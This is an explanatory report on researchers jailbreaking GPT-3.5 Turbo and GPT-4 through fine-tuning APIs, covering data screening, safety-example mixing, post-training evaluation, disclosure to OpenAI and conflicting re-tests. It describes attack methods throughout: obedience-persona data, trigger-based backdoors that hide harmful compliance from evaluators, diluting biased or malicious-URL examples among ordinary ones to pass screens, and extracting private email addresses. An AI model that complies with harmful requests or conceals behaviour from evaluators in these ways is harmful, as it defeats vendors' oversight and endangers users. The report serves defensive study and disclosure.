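# Notifying AI vendors of fine-tuning API jailbreaks, and how well the fixes worked

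## How fine-tuning services work and where a vendor can step in

Fine-tuning means further training an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one kind of work. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by using billions of numbers called weights to calculate which words are likely to come next, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. At various times since 2023, they have also let customers adapt some of these models through a fine-tuning API, a service that trains a model on data the customer uploads and lets the customer query the result without seeing the weights.

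Vendors train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malware. From 2023 on, researchers repeatedly showed that a customer could use a fine-tuning API to remove those refusals, sometimes with training data that looked harmless. They reported attacks to the vendors, and the vendors changed their defences. The way fine-tuning works makes it harder to establish how much those changes achieved than it would be for a fix to an ordinary software bug.

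### What the training does

A customer starts by preparing a file of examples, each consisting of a prompt and the answer the customer would like the model to give. The file can be short. In its guide for developers, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements from 50 to 100. The training program then looks for weights that make the following sum as small as possible, where θ stands for the weights and p for the probability that the model gives to the desired answer:

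$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i)$$

If the model gives the desired answer a probability close to 1, that example adds almost nothing to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the sum would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the sum, and moves on to the next batch. It may go through the whole file several times. Google Cloud describes this procedure to customers as minimising the difference between the model's predictions and the labels, which are the answers in the file. Some services reduce computation by training only a small set of added weights, which is called parameter-efficient tuning.

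Safety training changes the same weights as customer fine-tuning. After its first training on large amounts of text, a model does not consistently refuse harmful requests, so the vendor trains it further until refusal becomes the likely response. The sum above has no term that preserves those refusal probabilities, so nothing in the objective counteracts customer examples that shift the weights towards compliance.

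A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. They concluded that the tuning had taught the model little and had mostly removed guardrails on its existing capabilities. The breadth of the effect supports this conclusion, since ten examples could hardly have taught the model so much. They also found that fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content weakened refusals, though by less. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, Li, Liu and colleagues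 (2026) call such changes "safety alignment drift" and point out that drift can also make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### What the customer controls and what the vendor sees

The customer chooses the base model and the data. On OpenAI's service, the customer could also set the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a learning rate multiplier. When the job ends, the customer gets a name to use when querying the new model.

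The vendor runs everything else, so it has the uploaded file, the model before and after training, and in principle every later request and answer, but it does not know the customer's purpose. Contracts and privacy promises further limit what it can see. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) assured customers that their training data would stay inside their own environment on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, keeps only the final result of its safety evaluation (deployable or not deployable), according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Customers with medical or legal records have good reason to want such terms, but they leave an investigator with less evidence if someone later reports that a model passed when it should have failed.

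### One job, four points of defence

Suppose an insurer uploads 500 past exchanges with policyholders, hoping for a model that answers in the company's style. The vendor can step in at four points between the upload and the insurer's daily use of the model.

Data screening, the automatic checking of uploaded examples, takes place before training. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it said it would pass all training data through its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. Microsoft checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails and the customer is not charged. This kind of screening can stop an upload of openly harmful questions and answers, but it generally judges each example by itself (pointwise detection), so it does little against data whose examples are individually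 harmless.

Screening sometimes rejects honest customers' files. The insurer's exchanges might describe assaults and suicides, since people claim for both. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset as unsafe for its newer models, although the identical file trained without trouble on GPT-3.5. The customer had run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and the model flagged nothing. This is one user's account of a file nobody else could inspect, but it illustrates why a customer who sees only a general rejection message cannot tell which examples to remove.

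During training, the vendor can mix in safety examples, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. This adds a second sum to the formula, so weights that abandon refusal now increase the loss. The method works against drift whatever the cause, including accidental drift that the insurer's harmless data might produce, but it doesn't detect malicious customers. With too few safety examples, a determined customer's data outweighs them, but with too many, the insurer may get a model that refuses to discuss a burglary claim. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a vendor does this. Anthropic wrote that its fine-tuning technique preserved the low risk of harmful outputs in its Claude 3 models, but didn't explain the technique.

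After training, the vendor evaluates the model before the customer gets it. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and threatening hate speech. Each category has a pass threshold, and if the model misses one, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and applies thresholds that customers cannot change. These evaluations can catch problems that data screening misses because they test the model's behavior rather than its training data.

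Testing a fine-tuned model catches only the harmful behaviour that the test questions bring out. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how much such testing misses. The study used eight harmful fine-tunes, all made through OpenAI's service and able to get past its existing defences, and five harmless ones. Some of the harmful models misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger (a backdoor) or was written in a code the model had learned. An AI agent audited each model 20 times with each of several sets of tools. With only a standard benchmark of 330 plain harmful requests, the agent caught 19.4% of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 56.2% when it could also read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and adapt the benchmark to what it found in the data.

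The false positive rates are based on only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models, so a rate of 1% is a single false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection by the full audit fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, while a smaller set of tools still caught 45.3%. Part of the problem is that some of the "harmless" models had accidentally lost some of their refusals, so a high risk score for them is less of a mistake than it looks. Even a 1% rate matters to a vendor, because it would block the models of ten in every thousand honest customers.

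Safety scores also depend partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 checkpoints, or saved versions, of fine-tuned models and found that safety measurements shifted, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model near the threshold may therefore pass on one day and fail on another. Vendors also revise their tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same seed and settings. A reply resolved the problem by pointing to an update that OpenAI had since rolled out.

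Once the model is in use, the vendor's only remaining option is output moderation, in which classifiers check requests and answers as they pass. It checks real use and can stop a harmful answer however the model came to give it, but a classifier that cannot read an encoded answer will let it through. The insurer has to accept occasional blocked replies, some delay, and a vendor that reads its policyholders' messages. Henderson and colleagues raised the privacy concern in general terms, saying that closed models may be easier to defend than open ones, but that the defences may depend on companies inspecting all customer data by automated means.

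Since each defence misses some attacks, the obvious course is to use several. Li and colleagues provide some experimental support for this. They tested attacks and defences on open models and found that a defence built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

### The services up to 2025

OpenAI had sold fine-tuning of its older GPT-3 base models for some time, but those models had little safety training to lose. The relevant history begins on 22 August 2023, when OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks*, 2023). OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4, its stronger model. At its developer conference on 6 November 2023, it announced an experimental programme for GPT-4 fine-tuning (Crouse, *OpenAI DevDay*, TechRepublic, 2023). OpenAI said it would invite active users of GPT-3.5 fine-tuning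 to apply as the "quality and safety" of GPT-4 fine-tuning improved.

Google added tuning of Gemini 1.0 Pro to its developer services on 19 March 2024, the date on the updated post *Tune Gemini Pro in Google AI Studio or with the Gemini API* (Hu and Ganesh, 2024). By 8 August it had opened tuning of the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash to all developers, according to *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024). Anthropic did not run a comparable service on its own platform in this period, but it offered tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model of that generation, through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, in preview from 10 July 2024. General release followed on 1 November, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), which described Bedrock as the only managed service for tuning Claude.

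On 20 August 2024 OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to every paying developer. Its announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), mentioned continuous automated safety evaluations and usage monitoring. The GPT-3.5 Turbo announcement a year earlier had mentioned only data screening. The change suggests that OpenAI no longer wanted to rely on screening alone, though product announcements don't list every defence.

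Access to fine-tuning had begun to narrow by 2025. Google retired the last tunable model in its Gemini API that May, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, but kept tuning available on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. OpenAI extended its service to the GPT-4.1 models, then began winding the service down in May 2026.

### Why a fix is harder to make than a software patch

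Software security has an established procedure for weaknesses like this. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible and allows time for a fix, commonly 90 days. The private report keeps attackers from learning of the flaw while users are still exposed, and the deadline gives the company a reason to act promptly. The company changes the code and distributes the corrected version, called a patch. The researcher then publishes the flaw, and others can repeat the attack on the patched program to see whether it still works.

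The routine works well when the flaw is in a specific part of the code. Suppose a program crashes because it never checks the length of a name typed into a form. A programmer adds the check, reruns the input that caused the crash, and can usually explain from the code why no other long name will cause it. If the company hosts the program itself, as AI vendors do, it can install the patch for every customer at once.

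A model that has learned to comply with harmful requests has no faulty line of code to correct, because the training program worked as intended when it raised the probability of the answers in the customer's file. A vendor could remove the weakness entirely by no longer selling fine-tuning. Otherwise, it can reject more data, add more safety examples, test the tuned model harder or moderate its answers more strictly. Most of these measures depend on a statistical judgement with a threshold, so an attacker can look for data that falls just on the permitted side. If the vendor makes the threshold stricter, it turns away more customers like the insurer.

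Re-tests also become harder to interpret. An outside researcher can see that a job failed or that the tuned model now refuses, but usually can't see which defence was responsible or whether the vendor has since changed the base model. Results can vary between runs even when the system is unchanged. If the original attack no longer works, the vendor may have fixed the weakness or may only have started blocking that dataset. The researcher has to try variations the vendor has not seen to find out which.

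## GPT-3.5 Turbo, October 2023: ten training examples and an early notice to OpenAI

On 5 October 2023, 44 days after OpenAI began offering fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford showed that customers could use the service to remove the model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained the model on three kinds of data: openly harmful examples, harmless-looking examples meant to make the model obey any request, and public datasets that an honest customer might use. They repeated the experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published, so the results allow a comparison between a closed model and an open one.

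### How the study measured harm

The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the researchers took from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. The categories include malware, fraud and physical harm, as well as political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The researchers left out some forbidden uses, such as medical diagnosis, because the models mostly complied with those requests even before fine-tuning.

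GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the most harmful), using the company's policy and the request. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5. This is a strict version of the attack success rate because half-helpful answers don't count. The researchers preferred GPT-4 scoring to simpler methods because moderation classifiers mostly detect toxic language and can miss politely worded instructions for a fraud. Searching for stock refusal phrases also fails when the model apologises and then complies. They checked GPT-4's scores against those of human raters.

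The comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning is fairly well controlled. None of the harmful training examples appeared in the test, and both times the model generated text without random sampling and with the same system prompt. The system prompt differed between datasets, which is why the untuned model's rate varies between 0% and 5.5%.

Qi and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores how serious each harm is. An election leaflet and a working computer virus can both score 5, and the study did not test whether harmful instructions would work. A 30% rate therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were dangerous.

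### What each kind of data did

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples (highest result) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
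| Dolly, a harmless public dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, damaged its safety almost as much as using a hundred. The researchers inferred that safety training had changed the models only superficially. Later work from Princeton offers an explanation, which is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, according to Princeton Engineering's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*. If so, a customer's data only has to change how answers begin, because the model can already produce the rest.

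For the implicitly harmful data, the researchers wrote ten examples that gave the model a new persona devoted to obedience. None contained toxic or sensitive wording. The test requests also addressed the persona, but the untuned model refused them all, so the training must account for the rise to 87.3%. The result depended heavily on how long the training ran, and one shorter run reached only 7.3%. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) later reported a success rate of only 1.3% for this kind of data on GPT-4o, a newer model.

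Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday instructions and helpful answers, such as a reply to a question about the primary colours, but training on them still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate at least about fivefold. Refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others, and this pattern recurred across repeated runs and in both models. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered those categories less thoroughly, though they could not rule out a bias in the pretraining data. If thin coverage is the cause, a vendor could strengthen safety training in those categories before offering a model for fine-tuning.

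After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher harmfulness rate than Llama-2 in every row of the table, so keeping its weights secret gave it no visible protection. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) argued that letting customers fine-tune a closed model moves its risks closer to an open model's. This was a fair description of OpenAI's service in October 2023. But the comparison leaves out that OpenAI could still add defences for every customer, while Meta could not recall copies of Llama-2 that people had already downloaded.

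According to Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, a paper on "shadow alignment" published a day earlier reached much the same conclusion. Its researchers used different methods and worked only with open models, which makes it less likely that the finding was specific to one test or to OpenAI's training program.

### The fixes that the researchers tested

OpenAI already screened training data, so the researchers first examined why the screen had let theirs through. They ran the 100 openly harmful examples through several moderation tools. OpenAI's public Moderation API flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, Perspective API flagged 4% and 17%, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. The screen that OpenAI applied to fine-tuning jobs flagged none of the examples. Qi and colleagues thought OpenAI might have set it to reject less data than the public tool would,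 which would make sense for a company that did not want to turn away customers.

Their GPT-4 judge, by contrast, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. OpenAI therefore had a model that could recognise this data, and it had said at launch that its screening included a GPT-4-based system. The screening seems to have missed openly harmful data because of its instructions and thresholds, which a vendor can correct fairly quickly. The test covered only harmful data, so it doesn't show how many harmless files a stricter screen would reject.

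The same judge and the other tools flagged none of the ten implicitly harmful examples. Checking examples one at a time could not help, since each was acceptable by itself. Qi and colleagues expected a "cat-and-mouse game" in which vendors improve their screens and attackers write data to get past them.

The researchers also tried mixing safety examples into the training data as a defence. They had no access to OpenAI's training program, so they imitated this defence by adding refusals to the data they uploaded.

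When the training data contained 100 openly harmful examples, adding ten safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 72.1%. Adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 to 23.0%. The method worked better with the ten implicitly harmful examples, where ten safety examples cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. It helped less with Alpaca, where the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The small differences between those last three rates may be due to chance, given how much safety scores varied with the random seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

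In every case the tuned model stayed less safe than the original. Qi and colleagues had expected this, because vendors train the original model to refuse using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a longer process in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. A few hundred example refusals are a cruder substitute. The attacker also decides how much harmful data to upload, and the results suggest that the vendor has to add safety examples roughly in proportion. The study did not measure how much less useful these added examples would make the model for honest customers.

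Henderson and colleagues later listed a more thorough option: rerunning the vendor's safety training on each model after the customer has tuned it. This seems unlikely to become routine because customers pay so little per job. When OpenAI launched the service, its example of a training job cost the customer $2.40.

The last test was whether an attacker could get around post-training evaluation. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger, close to the untuned model's 1.8%, and 63.3% with it.

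An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger would probably pass this model, and there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. The backdoor did make the attack less effective, since 63.3% is well below the 91.8% that the same number of harmful examples produced without one. The training file also contained 100 openly harmful answers, which OpenAI's screen let through but a stricter one could have caught, so the experiment shows the weakness of relying on evaluation alone.

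A more distant hope was to make the base model hard to retrain for harm. Stanford HAI described an early experiment with such "self-destructing" models. In a limited setting, an attacker who tried to repurpose one did little better than an attacker who started with an untrained model. Nobody had shown that this worked on a model of GPT-3.5 Turbo's size.

### Why screening cannot prevent accidental loss

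When OpenAI opened the service, it said it was screening data "to preserve the default model's safety features" through fine-tuning. The Alpaca and Dolly results undercut that reasoning, because screening is meant to catch unsafe content and these datasets did not need any to weaken refusals. A more accurate screen would not help, since it should still accept harmless examples such as a question about primary colours.

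The effect also depends on the model and the training settings. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by 26 percentage points and Llama-2's by 16. The researchers could also vary the training settings on Llama-2, and more aggressive settings generally did more damage with the same examples. To predict the loss of safety from the file alone, a vendor would need to know how a particular model responds to that file under particular settings. The practical way to find out is to train the model and test it, which is post-training evaluation rather than data screening.

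The vendor could reject every dataset that resembles Alpaca, but it would then reject much of what customers want to upload, including the insurer's 500 exchanges, because those datasets also consist of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes of the accidental loss of safety. The model may forget some of its safety training as new examples change its weights, or there may be a tension between being helpful and refusing harmful requests, so that training only on helpful answers makes the model refuse less. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two. Under either explanation, the remedy has to act on the model, by including refusals in the training data or by checking afterwards that the model still refuses harmful requests.

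Evaluating the fine-tuned model is more promising for honest customers than against attackers, because an honest customer has not hidden a trigger. However, a customer whose model fails the evaluation is left with a blocked model and no offending example to remove. Mixing safety examples into the training data avoids this problem, but in the Alpaca experiment it removed less than half of the increase in harmful responses.

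An honest customer may also never notice that fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. The researchers imagined a company that tunes a model for a school tutoring app and assumes that the original safeguards still apply. If the app then harms a pupil, it is unclear who is liable, because the company's own tuning may have broken the causal link to the vendor. Henderson and colleagues recommended telling customers plainly that the base model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Such a warning is easy for the vendor to give, but it helps only customers who can test their own models.

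Qi and colleagues suggested that an attacker might exploit the same finding by searching for entirely benign datasets that weaken refusals the most, but they did not test this. Such a dataset would contain no more harmful content for a screening system to flag than an honest customer's.

### The notice to OpenAI

The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publication. They described the contact as early but gave no date. The experiments, the notice and any time for a fix all fell within the service's first 44 days, about half the 90-day disclosure period common in software security. Relations seem to have been friendly, since OpenAI had granted the group research credits and the paper mentions continuing discussions about making fine-tuning safer.

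Early notice made the study harder to check, because lower numbers in a later replication might reflect new defences rather than errors in the original results. Qi and colleagues warned readers that OpenAI might add defences after their tests, and they accepted this drawback for the sake of safer models. The Llama-2 experiments partly offset the problem, because the published weights stay the same and other researchers can rerun those tests at any time.

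At first the researchers withheld their 330 test requests and the models' answers, because some tuned models had produced what might be real links to malicious websites. They promised to release their code without all the data needed for the attack, arguing that the code would reveal little since normal fine-tuning already weakened refusals. But they printed the ten implicitly harmful examples in full. So that others could check the measurements, they also reported results on a public set of harmful requests that they considered less practical for real misuse.

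By the time their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had made the test requests available to verified researchers who signed an agreement. They had to work out most of this policy themselves. Henderson and colleagues complained that AI safety researchers still lacked guidelines for releasing such material, and asked governments to consider legal protection for those who test models responsibly.

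OpenAI does not appear to have published what it changed in response. The closest it came was mentioning automated evaluations of tuned models when it announced GPT-4o fine-tuning in August 2024. The Alpaca and Dolly results were a reason to run such evaluations, so the notice may have played a part. But the announcement came more than ten months after the paper and does not mention it, and other groups had reported their own attacks by then.

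## GPT-4, late 2023: a fix and two conflicting re-tests

OpenAI next offered fine-tuning for GPT-4, and outside researchers attacked the service before most customers could use it. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reported that training on 340 harmful examples removed most of the model's refusals. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The researchers, from the University of Illinois and Stanford, were red-teaming the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses, in collaboration with OpenAI. They told OpenAI what they had found, and OpenAI changed its defences. Two groups then retested the same training data and reached opposite conclusions about whether it still worked.

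### What 340 examples did to GPT-4

The researchers wanted a model that would answer harmful requests and remain as capable as before. They collected requests that OpenAI's terms forbid, used an open model without safety training to write answers, and discarded the harmless answers. This left 340 of 539 examples. The open model was weaker than GPT-4, so training on its answers might have made GPT-4 less capable.

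They then tested GPT-4 on 59 forbidden requests. The untuned model fulfilled four of them, an attack success rate of 6.8%, and the fine-tuned model fulfilled 56, or 94.9%. Three of the four that the untuned model fulfilled were borderline, such as a request for an article promoting gambling, so it had refused nearly all the clearly forbidden requests.

One researcher generated the answers and another labelled them without knowing which model had written each one. They counted any answer that gave the information as a success, even if it also discouraged the user. Qi and colleagues had counted only the most harmful answers, so the 94.9% for GPT-4 can't be compared directly with their 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With only 59 requests, the GPT-4 figure is also uncertain by several percentage points, though chance could not explain a rise of 88 points.

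The 94.9% figure comes from test requests that resembled the training examples, and the tuned model was less compliant outside that range. It refused direct questions about making weapons, but after a few turns of conversation that made it more agreeable, it gave answers the researchers judged useful. The untuned GPT-4 kept refusing after similar preparation. The tuning had therefore weakened refusals on unfamiliar subjects without removing them.

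GPT-4 lost little of its ability. Its score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and the largest drop on any of the five benchmarks was three percentage points, on a test of common-sense reasoning. It stayed far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on every benchmark except a measure of how informative its answers were, where every model scored above 95%. An attacker would therefore get GPT-4's knowledge and reasoning even though a weaker model had written the training answers. This fits Henderson and colleagues' view that such tuning mostly removes guardrails.

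Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the attack would cost under $245. About $180 of this was for preparing the data, mostly wages for people to write the requests. Training would cost about $63, but that figure is a guess. OpenAI had no public price for tuning GPT-4, so the researchers assumed it would cost 30 times as much as tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The re-tests

Zhan and colleagues reran their method after OpenAI added its mitigations. They found that OpenAI now filtered certain harmful prompts, which made the attack harder, but that "our training examples still pass the safety mechanisms put in place". They gave no new success rate and did not describe the mitigations further.

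Their two findings are hard to reconcile, and the paper's brief account of the re-test fits two explanations. The filter may have applied to uploaded data and caught some harmful prompts, but not the ones in their file. Or it may have applied to requests sent to the finished model, in which case the file could pass the data screen even though the resulting model was less useful to an attacker. OpenAI would have a different problem to solve in each case.

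The other re-test came from FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. On 20 December 2023 it published *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), which describes attacks on GPT-4's newer features. The group also tried to fine-tune GPT-4 on the dataset from Zhan and colleagues, but OpenAI's screen flagged the data and blocked the job. The group concluded that OpenAI had removed that vulnerability.

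If the FAR AI test came second, a simple explanation is that OpenAI's first fix was partial and the company tightened its screen over the following weeks. If it came first, the screen had either become weaker again or treated the two groups differently.

The publication dates do not settle the order. Zhan and colleagues first released their paper in November 2023, about a month before FAR AI's results, then published a peer-reviewed version, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2024), at NAACL, a language processing conference. They date their statement that the examples still passed only "at the time of writing", so they could have run the re-test before the first release or while revising the paper in 2024.

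The same text describes GPT-4 as the most capable model available and says that OpenAI did not yet support tuning it directly, so much of the wording seems to date from late 2023. This supports the earlier date and makes it somewhat more likely that FAR AI tested later and met a stricter screen. The evidence is weak, because researchers often leave old sentences in place when they revise a paper.

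Both groups could also have been right at the same time. Zhan and colleagues had access through a red-teaming arrangement, and OpenAI may have applied different settings to their account. A threshold-based screen may also accept a file in one format and reject it in another. OpenAI could check its own records, but it does not appear to have published when it changed the screen or what the change did.

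### What the stricter screen let through

FAR AI's tests do show that OpenAI's data screening had become better at catching openly harmful data. In October 2023 the screen had flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December it was rejecting openly harmful datasets for GPT-4, including sets other than the one that Zhan and colleagues had reported, so OpenAI had evidently done more than block that one file.

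Fine-tuning on harmless data could still jailbreak GPT-4. After Pelrine and colleagues tuned it on 100 benign examples, it answered 71.2% of the harmful requests in their test. The rate was 80.8% when they tuned it on two benign datasets in turn, first ordinary text like the material models initially learn language from, then harmless instructions with helpful answers.

In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Exploitable by Default*, FAR AI's founder, Adam Gleave, gave explanations similar to those of Qi and colleagues. He said that fine-tuning on ordinary text, such as old novels, pulls the model back towards its state before safety training, while fine-tuning on helpful answers teaches it always to help. He also suggested that larger models might be more at risk because they learn from fewer examples. Comparing FAR AI's figures with Qi and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot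 confirm this, since the two groups used different requests and data.

The method of questioning also affected the rates. Pelrine and colleagues noted that they sometimes needed "straightforward prompt engineering", adjusting the wording or format of a request until the model responds as intended. Their results are therefore a good guide to what someone trying to misuse the tuned model could get from it, but a less certain guide to what would happen in an honest customer's app, where most users would ask plainly and give up after a refusal.

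Even so, FAR AI could query these models after training. Either OpenAI was not yet running a post-training evaluation on them, or the evaluation passed models that would answer most of a standard set of harmful requests. A test with plain requests might have missed some of this harmful compliance, given the prompting FAR AI needed, but such broad compliance is much easier to find than a backdoor with a secret trigger.

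FAR AI also got a small amount of biased data past OpenAI's screen. The researchers wanted a model that answered most questions normally but described one politician, Hillary Clinton, in consistently negative terms. Fifteen biased examples were enough to produce a noticeable slant. The screen flagged such examples when they were uploaded alone, but accepted the same 15 when they were mixed with 2,269 ordinary ones. The method also worked with Donald Trump as the target.

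The biased examples made up about 0.7% of the mixed file. OpenAI has not disclosed how its screen weighs individual flags, but any screen that makes mistakes would have trouble with such a small share. A screen that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary examples would flag about 23 of the 2,269 in the file, more than the total number of biased ones. At that error rate, a vendor that rejected every file with 15 or more flags would turn away most honest customers with files of that size.

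The vendor could delete the flagged examples and train on the rest. This would help if the screen caught most of the biased examples, and an honest customer would lose only a few. Gleave pointed out that an attacker could rewrite the data until enough of it passed, so this defence would make the attack harder but not impossible. Other researchers later used much the same dilution method against newer models from several vendors.

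Post-training evaluation would probably miss the biased model too. A standard set of harmful requests contains few questions about Clinton's record, and the model behaves normally on almost everything else. Gleave thought that a vendor would have to monitor the model in use to catch such a narrow fault. That might be acceptable for political bias, since the vendor could stop the service after some biased answers, but he argued that that would be too late once a model had given someone the plans for a weapon.

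Two smaller experiments involved harms that a filter for violence or hate would not normally detect. In one, the researchers tuned GPT-4 on 35 programming answers in which they had replaced ordinary web addresses with a malicious site's address. The tuned model inserted that address in its answers to two of three test questions. Three questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that the method can work. A careful reader could spot the unfamiliar address in an answer, but a classifier trained to find toxic language would not flag what otherwise looks like a routine coding example.

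In the other experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples weakened GPT-4's refusal to reveal private email addresses. The researchers asked the tuned model for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who were not in the fine-tuning data, and it got at least ten right. Some of these addresses were hard to guess from the person's name, so the model must have memorised at least a few during its original training. The immediate harm was limited if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 only on public text, as Gleave thought likely. It would be greater for a model trained on a company's private messages.

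### Whether FAR AI notified OpenAI

FAR AI does not appear to have said publicly whether or when it told OpenAI about these results before publishing them. Its December post describes the attacks but does not mention notifying OpenAI. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave said his organisation would "definitely tell the developer first" if it discovered a vulnerability in a leading model, and would usually allow four weeks to three months for a fix. He was describing a general policy and did not say how FAR AI had applied it to the GPT-4 findings.

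FAR AI published 44 days after OpenAI announced its GPT-4 fine-tuning programme, so any notice it gave OpenAI was probably short. If its researchers gained access on the day of the announcement, they would have had to find and report the weaknesses within about 16 days to give OpenAI four weeks' notice. They may have had access earlier, as Zhan and colleagues seem to have had.

Gleave did not expect that waiting longer would produce a complete fix, because making fine-tuning safe would require new research and might take years. The best immediate measure was to restrict access to the service. OpenAI was already doing this for GPT-4 by inviting selected customers, which also gave it some chance of knowing who was uploading data.

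If a weakness may take years to fix, a researcher has to decide whether to publish before then. Gleave favoured publication because the attacks were fairly obvious, had not yet caused large harms, and would interest many capable researchers outside the AI companies. He also worried that companies would have a strong incentive to play down failures that only they knew about, but he accepted that publication might give ideas to less sophisticated attackers. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, was more hesitant. He had told OpenAI about a simple prompt that turned GPT-4 into a tool for targeted email fraud, and had waited to share it publicly until a newer version refused it.

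### Blocking a dataset and removing a weakness

The two re-tests produced conflicting results on whether OpenAI would still accept 340 particular examples. That conflict matters less than the broader finding by Zhan and colleagues that a few hundred examples could make a model that refused harmful requests fulfill most of them, with little loss of ability.

If a vendor blocks only the reported file, an attacker can make another one. Zhan and colleagues estimated that new data of the same kind would cost about $180, and their assistants had written the first 69 requests by hand in around an hour. That expense might deter someone who was merely curious but would not deter a criminal group.

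OpenAI's stricter screen also rejected other openly harmful datasets, so an attacker could no longer simply reword the examples and upload them. The red-teaming by Zhan and colleagues probably contributed to this improvement.

The fix still acted on the training data, but the weakness was in how the model responded to training. FAR AI said the reported vulnerability had been removed, yet it reached a harmfulness rate of 71.2% by fine-tuning on 100 examples that contained nothing harmful. Its conclusion is correct if the vulnerability was the ability to upload the dataset originally reported, but fine-tuning could still remove GPT-4's refusals in December 2023.

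To test whether a vendor has removed the weakness, researchers would need to fine-tune the model on many kinds of data, including harmless data and data written after the fix, and then measure whether it still refuses harmful requests. Even if many attacks failed, an untried dataset might still work. Davies, Winsor and colleagues later argued in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that any defence that judges each example or answer by itself has limits that better classifiers cannot overcome.

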